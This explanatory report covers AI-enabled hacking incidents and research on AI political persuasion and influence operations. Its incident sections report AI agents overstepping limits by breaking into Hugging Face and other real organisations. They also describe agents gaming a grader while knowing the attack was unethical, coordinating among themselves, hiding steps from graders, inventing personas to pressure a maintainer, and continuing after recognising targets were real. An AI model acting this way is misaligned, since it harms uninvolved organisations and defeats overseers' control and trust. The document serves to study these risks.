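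Anthropic also concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. According to CyberScoop, one case in Anthropic's report involved Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry". If Anthropic is right, more people can now carry out serious attacks, whether or not they supervise their agents.

Human supervision also seems to be decreasing. People directed the operation in the extortion case and approved each major stage in GTG-1002. For the 2026 cases, Anthropic mentions only that people set targets and reviewed stolen data. Its description is general and may leave out approvals in between, but Anthropic also says that AI's role has become increasingly autonomous.

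### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The test's developers unintentionally included programs that cannot be exploited that way, which they estimate make up 30 to 40% of the targets. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days, with the filters that block hacking in its public products turned off for the test. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet.

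According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

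Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to trick the program that would grade them. One suggested that Hugging Face might hold useful data. Another found users' login details exposed on the internet, and on 11 July the agents got into the company's systems. Before the attack, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

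The attack on Hugging Face was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they expected the grader to read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so submitting those answers would have earned a perfect score.

METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they expected it to help the other agents. Fortune had reported in late July, before these findings, that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

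No person gave the agents orders, but they often assigned work to one another. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they were so willing. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on agents following instructions, because the instructions may come from another agent that is breaking the rules.

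The agents did real but limited harm. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system, took company credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Within 13 hours of first getting in, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They also tried to alter some of Hugging Face's code, but the change never went live. They misused an account at a second company and broke into an application that a customer was running at a third.

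The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. By then, its agents had broken into parts of those systems too. The company connected the two incidents the next day.

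OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to prevent this. In May, a team saw agents messaging one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed that route and resumed testing on 7 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the messages meant. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but people there did decide to keep running agents that had already gone beyond their limits.

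The hacking task these agents were given surely explains part of their behavior, but two events from May suggest that it does not explain all of it. An agent completing a spreadsheet tried to break through to the internet because the task referred to files it could not open. Days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing protein data file. Neither task was about hacking, but each agent lacked something it needed and tried to get it without permission.

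The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from its own records. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 agent transcripts.

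Even so, OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions for that investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the result. METR says any important removals are marked. The investigators also had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, which made several errors. About 7% of the transcripts included steps that the agents had disguised, apparently as small tests of how to fool the grader, and METR could not rule out that it had missed some. These problems make the exact counts less certain but give little reason to doubt that the main events happened.

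### Anthropic's three breached organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

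In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional company in the exercise happened to have the same name as the real company's website. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry without choosing a victim. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date it saw was in 2026.

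In the last case, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic sees these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude had false information about where it was. This explanation is fair for the internal model, which stopped when it understood the situation, and partly fair for Mythos. It is a weak defence of Opus 4.7, which had the right information by the end and carried on. Anthropic also says its newest model behaved best, though it admits that three unplanned incidents are too few to show a trend.

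Six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in a breach. The rate at which Claude would attack a real system it could reach may be much higher. Anthropic and Irregular did the review, and an independent one by METR was still under discussion when Anthropic published. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

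### The UK institute's 122 runs

A mistaken belief about internet access played a smaller part in AISI's own incident. The institute had deliberately given the agents access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and set no explicit limits on what they could do online. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

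Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos's 43 runs, about a fifth, included at least one such action, compared with one of Sol's 35. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, so they provide far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages directly to real people. It left an offer of help for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

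The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of one of the files and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was alert. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour, much faster than OpenAI had managed.

Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible without going beyond it. This resembles the ExploitGym tasks, and impossible tasks probably encourage agents to go beyond the challenge. But AISI also saw this in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

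AISI was investigating its own mistake, but GitHub, where much of this happened, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms. AISI also planned a review by METR.

### Why the least supervised attacks came from tests

| Case | Who chose the target | Who decided to go on | Who has described or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Human operators | Human operators, at each main stage | Anthropic |
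| Russian espionage campaign | Human operators | Agents for much of the work, with people reviewing the theft | Anthropic, and Microsoft on one method |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | People, sometimes through automated searches | People and agents, in unclear proportions | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | Agents | Agents, while OpenAI kept the tests running | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
| Anthropic's tests | Chance or the model | The model, which stopped in one case | Anthropic and Irregular |
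| AISI's test | Agents | Agents, until AISI ended the runs | AISI, and GitHub in part |

The attacks with the least human direction all came from organisations that were testing AI, while spies and criminals still had people make the main decisions. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the test incidents were a publicity stunt for powerful new models. That is hard to believe of Hugging Face, which reported the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, or of AISI, which has no model to sell. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, made a better objection after Anthropic's disclosure, writing that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's incident brings the total to three organisations, but they were running similar tests, two of them with Mythos 5 and two with GPT-5.6 Sol.

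The two groups may differ partly because of what attackers are able to do. The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos. They had to get past safeguards, which the testers had switched off for their own tests, and they risked losing their accounts. Few criminals could run tens of thousands of agents for days. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked Claude's actions in its three incidents, and METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the steps against Hugging Face.

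But an undirected attack does not require the strongest model or a huge number of agents. Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with basic techniques and carried on without anyone telling it to. Attackers have used models from the same family, and open-weight models with removable safeguards are only months behind the best closed ones on hacking tests. It seems likely that some attackers could already leave an agent to attack a weakly protected organisation on its own.

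Spies may not want to let AI agents work unsupervised. A spy wants particular secrets and wants to stay hidden, so an agent that wanders into other companies or invents its findings is a liability. Few intelligence services would tolerate agents like OpenAI's, which left thousands of traces and attacked a well-known company for information that was no use to anybody. A criminal who will rob any company he can get into has less reason to supervise, and an attacker who only wants to cause damage has even less. If this is right, better models will probably replace the human operator in extortion and sabotage sooner than in espionage.

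The other possibility is that unsupervised attacks by criminals have happened without anyone recognising them. A developer can search the complete records of its own tests, including the model's reasoning. Anthropic found its six runs only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. When someone misuses Claude, Anthropic sees only the part of the operation that goes through the model, and it decides which cases to publish. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what the model did.

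The victims cannot fill this gap very well. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but could not tell whose it was until OpenAI came forward. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and the Australian government learned from OpenAI about the June intrusion into its website. If criminals had been running any of these agents, nobody would have informed the victims.

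## Can AI conversations change how people vote?

Ballots do not show what persuaded a voter, so researchers study AI persuasion in experiments, where they know who talked to a chatbot and what each person thought beforehand. In these experiments, about ten minutes of text conversation with an AI shifts political opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. The effect on votes is much less certain, because most of the shift fades within months and researchers pay participants, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot for free.

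### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a political statement. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to join a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so any difference between their second ratings should come from the conversation.

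The effect is the average final rating in the first group minus the average in the control group. If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or a tenth of them by 80 while the rest didn't move. This does not mean that 8% of people changed sides, because a person who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the statement, while one who moves from 48 to 52 now supports it. To find out how quickly the effect fades, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

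### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word text it had written, and the newer GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A smaller body of research points the other way, including *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result probably deserves more weight because the study was so large, but the benefit of conversation may depend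 on how researchers set it up.

The two studies agree more closely on the effect of using personal data. Argyle and her co-authors saw no clear gain from tailoring messages to the recipient, and in the British experiments tailoring added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring, since a common fear is that AI will find the perfect argument for each voter.

*Post-training*, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, made a much bigger difference. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also helped,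 producing a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points produced by telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

Both percentages are relative gains, so a 51% increase does not mean that half the audience changed its mind. The United Nations panel repeats both figures but writes that prompting can "add a further 27%", as if the second gain came on top of the first, when the study measured each against its own baseline. The finding about the small model is more relevant to the UN's fears, because a group with little money could run such a model itself, without a company's safeguards.

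### Where the Panel's 25 points come from

The Panel also reports that one model optimised for persuasion shifted "opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points". It cites two studies, but the figure almost certainly comes from the British one, because David Rand, a senior author of both, used nearly the same words about the British experiments in a Cornell University release. AIhub reposted the release as *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

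The preprint of that study gives a slightly higher estimate of 26.5 points for people who initially disagreed with the statement, using the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personal data and post-training. Among all participants, the same combination shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and the average combination by 9.4.

"Opposition voters" is therefore misleading. The participants were British adults who opposed a particular policy, and they rated that policy rather than choosing a candidate or party. The Panel says the result came from a laboratory setting, but a reader could easily think that a quarter of a party's supporters had switched sides.

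The 25-point shift was also measured just after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in their first experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the larger shift faded at the same rate, about 9 to 11 points would be left, but the follow-up did not cover the most persuasive combination.

### Experiments during three elections

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closer to measuring votes. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants in each country to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*, the chatbots also tried to make their candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's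 supporters less likely to.

The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. They exchanged three rounds of messages with it. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The effects were larger among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot arguing for a person's less favoured candidate moved opinions by roughly 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew both candidates well.

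A later study suggests that this ability is common among recent models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven recent models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments and found that the models shifted attitudes more.

Rand also said that about one in 25 American participants and one in 10 Canadians and Poles reported a change in voting intention after talking to the AI, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These figures are more useful than points on a scale, but people may forget what they told a researcher or not vote at all. About a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month.

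### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI is better than skilled humans at changing opinions. They ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

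To find human persuaders to compete against AI, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The top performers won up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's advantage |
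|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only a point, which could have been chance.

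Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. Once the researchers made it write and reply at roughly the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say in a few minutes, and a real campaign would have no reason to slow it down.

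The last experiment extended the comparison with canvassers from opinions to donations. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had worked for. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

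This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. But the participants gave up at most a pound, for a cause many of them probably liked. Canvassers may also do better in person, where they can build rapport.

It is also risky to infer how people will vote from changes in their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as showing that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which change opinions best, were less effective at getting people to act.

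In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again in an unplanned follow-up. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, the researchers used a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect from either. A single conversation in spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November, although repeated conversations might do more.

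### Persuasion and accuracy

The AI relies on factual claims, but some of them are wrong. In the British study of 2025, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and that share fell as the models became more persuasive. For a version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told the model to use information. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

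The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. Telling a large open-weight model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model made to produce many claims runs out of reliable ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may also be avoidable, since another kind of post-training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

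But people rarely noticed when the AI was wrong. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of false claims a persuader made and participants' sense that it had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a dishonest campaign would have little reason to make its chatbot lie or to correct its errors.

The election experiments show that telling a chatbot to be truthful does not ensure that it is accurate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on them, warned that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to Nature Asia. If a model makes more mistakes when it argues for one side, a service that treats both candidates alike could still misinform their supporters unequally.

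### From conversations to votes

To change an election, a chatbot has to reach voters, change their minds and have the change last until polling day. The number of votes it changes is:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share who change their vote × share of changes that last

Suppose an election has 1,000,000 voters and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, talk to a campaign's chatbot. If 3% of those people, or 600, change how they plan to vote, and a third of those changes last until polling day, the campaign has changed 200 votes.

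The 3% is slightly below the 4% of Americans who reported a new voting intention, and the one-third matches the share of the American effect that remained after a month. The 2% is invented. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Number that changes | Low value | Votes changed | High value | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached (2%) | 0.1% | 10 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Share who change their vote (3%) | 1% | 67 | 10% | 667 |
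| Share of changes that last (one third) | 14% | 84 | 100% | 600 |

Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, so the most important is the one that could realistically change most. That is the share of voters reached, which could in principle rise fiftyfold, from 2% to everyone, or fall almost to zero if voters ignored the chatbot. It is also the number on which the experiments provide the least evidence. By comparison, the result would only triple if every change lasted, perhaps because the conversations took place the day before the vote, and would slightly more than triple at the 10% rate from Canada and Poland. The size of the electorate matters less, because a larger one usually also takes more votes to swing.

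Two hundred votes are 0.02% of the electorate. If all of them move from one leading candidate to the other, the gap changes by 400 votes, which would decide only an extremely close election. With all three high values, the campaign would change 20,000 votes and could close a gap of 4 percentage points, enough to decide many elections. These figures hold only if every change helps the same side. If the other candidate had an equally good chatbot, many of the changes would cancel out.

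### Reaching people outside a paid study

A proper field experiment would offer the chatbot to a random part of a real electorate, without paying anyone to use it, and compare how that group and the rest voted. None of the experiments described here did this. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, came closest, with two survey experiments and a simulation of real-world campaigning. They asked whether chatbots could persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply than ordinary campaign methods, taking into account both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. They found traditional methods much easier to scale and concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

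This fits the argument by Simon and his co-authors that attention limits misinformation more than supply does. The British participants' willingness to keep talking weakens the argument a little, because it suggests that people who start a political conversation with an AI often find it interesting. But those participants had signed up for a paid study, whereas someone who gets an unexpected campaign message can delete it.

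A campaign could hold 20,000 conversations without AI. At 14 minutes each, the typical length in the 2026 opinion experiments, they would take about 4,700 hours, or just over a week of full-time work for a hundred canvassers. At 20% reach, the same canvassers would need about three months, so AI would save much more labour, but the campaign would still need 200,000 people willing to talk.

Campaigns can start conversations by text message. In the United States they send billions of texts each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that AI already chats by text with voters and others on behalf of campaigns and covert influence operations. Texting can measurably affect voter behaviour, though that finding comes from earlier work on ordinary messages. Account checks on messaging services could keep an AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

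A campaign would have to persuade voters to use its chatbot, but the companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel, and some of them ask about politics. A company could make its chatbot favour a candidate, or a government could force it to. The bias might also be accidental, since the panel cites evidence that models reflect the ideology of their creators. Accidental bias would probably have a weaker effect than the ones found in these experiments, which tested deliberate persuasion, but it could reach far more voters than any campaign's own chatbot.

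## Can an influence campaign run itself, and has one changed an election?

An influence operation joins conversations people are already having, usually under false names, and tries to pass as an ordinary participant, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to find voters willing to talk to it. AI agents can now do much of this work, but in the operations that AI companies have exposed, people still chose the purpose, and most of the fake accounts reached few real voters. Nobody has shown that AI changed the result of a national election, although such an effect would be hard to prove.

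### The tasks in an influence operation

Most of the examples in this table come from Anthropic's September 2026 account of how people misused Claude.

| Task | What AI has done | Did it work unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an audience | Sorted Malaysian voters by constituency, using census and electoral data | Partly, after people had chosen the country and the side to support |
| Create accounts | Helped build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts | Partly, once people had set the software up |
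| Write | Produced thousands of articles in about 20 languages | Yes |
| Post | Helped build a program that published videos on a schedule | Yes, though this needs only ordinary software |
| Reply | Held live conversations while posing as a real activist | Partly, under standing instructions from people |
| Measure | Helped build dashboards that counted likes and views | Yes for clicks, but not for opinions or votes |
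| Adjust | Rewrote messages for different audiences | Not shown in response to how voters reacted |

Publishing videos on a timetable requires no planning, so the harder test is whether one agent can carry out every step of a campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of one such test, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated social media platform where moderators and opponents worked against it. The model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic used a version that had been trained less to refuse harmful requests. The ordinary version refused both tasks from the start.

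Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the 70 success criteria in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second, a modest improvement on the older Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic concluded, and outside evaluators agreed, that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage a network of false identities or coordinate what they posted. It was evidently less skilled at running such a network than at hacking. Companies have released stronger models since this test, and those may do better.

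### Swarms and synthetic consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what a more capable system might do. Its co-authors include Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and David Rand, who worked on the persuasion experiments. The paper defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue shared goals while varying what they say. Older bots tend to repeat one another, which helps platforms find them. The agents in a swarm also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

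The main danger they describe is *synthetic consensus*, a false impression that many independent people agree. Agents could join a football forum, a parents' group and a local politics page, and post the same complaint in each group's own style, while other agents liked the posts. A reader who saw the complaint in all three places might conclude that most people shared it. People often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so the reader might adopt the complaint and repeat it, becoming a real supporter of the campaign.

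No single agent has to argue well for this to work, so the experiments on AI conversations, which measured how far one persuader could move one person, provide little evidence about it. A swarm could also harass a journalist or candidate until the target withdrew from public life, or flood the web with text that future AI models would learn from. Schroeder and his co-authors believe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is already trying to influence AI models this way, because its sites have few human readers and seem designed for the programs that collect training data. They say the wider harms to democracy depend on how platforms, media and governments respond.

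*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) reports that AI agents in a simulated social network reproduced important features of real influence operations without human intervention. Telling the agents a little about their teammates produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy together. A swarm might therefore need less central management than a human team.

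Simulations are much weaker evidence about persuasion, because AI agents also play the audience. A simulated voter who adopts a hashtag may reflect a language model's prediction of how voters behave. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents a simulator for comparing campaigns, acknowledges that earlier work has shown the limits of simulated populations as well as their promise.

Past human-run operations also give reason for doubt. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI can reduce. Simon and Altay's work points to scarce attention instead. AI should make influence operations much more effective if labour was the problem, but it will mainly produce more unread posts if the problem was attention.

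### What operators have automated

In 2025 an influence-for-hire business came fairly close to running a swarm. Anthropic (2025) reported that the business used Claude to orchestrate more than 100 social media accounts that promoted clients' political views. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operators prioritized keeping the accounts active long-term over making posts go viral, and the fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. That figure counts the people they approached and does not measure how many answered or changed their minds.

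Anthropic described nine more operations in September 2026. One person in Bangladesh built a system that used Claude to invent news in fixed batches and turned the results into videos, which a second program published on a schedule. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. Of the nine operations, this one came closest to running itself. It still looks more like automated publishing than a swarm, because nothing in the published description suggests that the system studied viewers' reactions or changed its approach.

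An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used a more adaptable agent. The agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitated his style and discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. It kept its instructions in files, so it could continue without a person directing every session. But a committee approved material, and human reviewers corrected it.

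Some large operations still employ many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its account is based on status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit. The staff used Chinese AI models on their own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI could not independently check everything the user claimed, but it found online posts that closely matched this campaign.

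Google said in January 2025 that influence operators were using its Gemini models to research, translate, write and invent false identities. Microsoft found more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. That count reflects how widely governments have adopted AI but doesn't measure how many people saw the fake content.

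### How many real people responded

Investigators often rate an operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread more widely. The scale measures reach and visible consequences, not changes in opinion.

Most of the material in Anthropic's nine cases drew little or no real engagement. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The network also used more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles. Anthropic rated it Category Two because it saw no spread beyond the network. It rated a Kenyan operation that wrote tweets in batches of 50 Category One.

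The widest reach came through established media. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic received a Category Four rating because a radio station broadcast its material every day. OpenAI gave two other operations a low Category Four rating because they placed articles on news websites in Argentina and several African countries, even though their social media accounts attracted little attention.

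OpenAI's best evidence on this point comes from a network linked to Rybar, a Russian media group. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but it strongly suggests that the account's audience mattered more than who or what wrote the text.

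Two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also remained in Category One. The operators of one had asked for code to automate logins and interactions, so they were trying to automate more than writing. A Russian campaign did slightly better by inventing a research institute with supposed experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the campaign's website were copies of other people's work. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its posts elsewhere got few views.

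This record supports the view that getting attention is the main obstacle, but it is not a fair sample. AI companies sometimes stop an operation before it has built an audience, which makes failure look more common. As with hacking, they also miss operations that use open-weight models, and a swarm that people accepted as a real crowd might never be reported.

### Deepfakes before 2025

The best-known election cases involve one convincing fake rather than a swarm. The security company Recorded Future counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country among those it found. Scams were the most common purpose, so the total does not measure attempts to influence elections.

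In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had commissioned the calls. Biden won easily, so the calls did not change the result, but they may have kept some people from voting.

The fabricated recording in Slovakia's 2023 election is harder to dismiss because the candidate it attacked lost. His party finished about five percentage points behind the winner. To cause that gap by moving voters directly from one party to the other, the clip would have had to change about one vote in 40 nationwide. That is more than half the rate at which Americans reported a new voting intention after several minutes with a chatbot. One clip seems unlikely to have had such a large effect, though nobody can rule it out.

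Fakes can also help politicians who did say something embarrassing. Once people know that recordings can be fabricated, a politician can more plausibly claim that a genuine one is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the *liar's dividend*. Publicity about deepfakes may increase this benefit even if the deepfakes persuade nobody. Schroeder and colleagues describe a related problem with swarms, in which people accuse real opponents of being bots. Some operators might even welcome exposure, because it makes people less sure whom to trust.

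### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Twelve days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Its reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

Most of the public evidence from Romania was about things other than AI, although the court's mention of AI made the case an obvious example for people worried about automated interference. Declassified intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, both of which people can organise without generative AI. The authorities suspected Russian involvement, which Russia denied. The Romanian news outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for a TikTok campaign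 that ended up promoting Georgescu. None of this establishes how much of the material AI produced or how many votes it changed.

TikTok's recommendation system probably helped Georgescu's videos spread, and some people would count that as AI. But a system that ranks videos for viewers is very different from an agent that runs a campaign. The court cancelled the result, so Romania is good evidence that suspected online manipulation can overturn an election, but it is poor evidence that AI persuaded enough people to produce the original result. The centrist Nicușor Dan won the new election in May 2025, from which the authorities had excluded Georgescu.

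### The elections of 2025 and 2026

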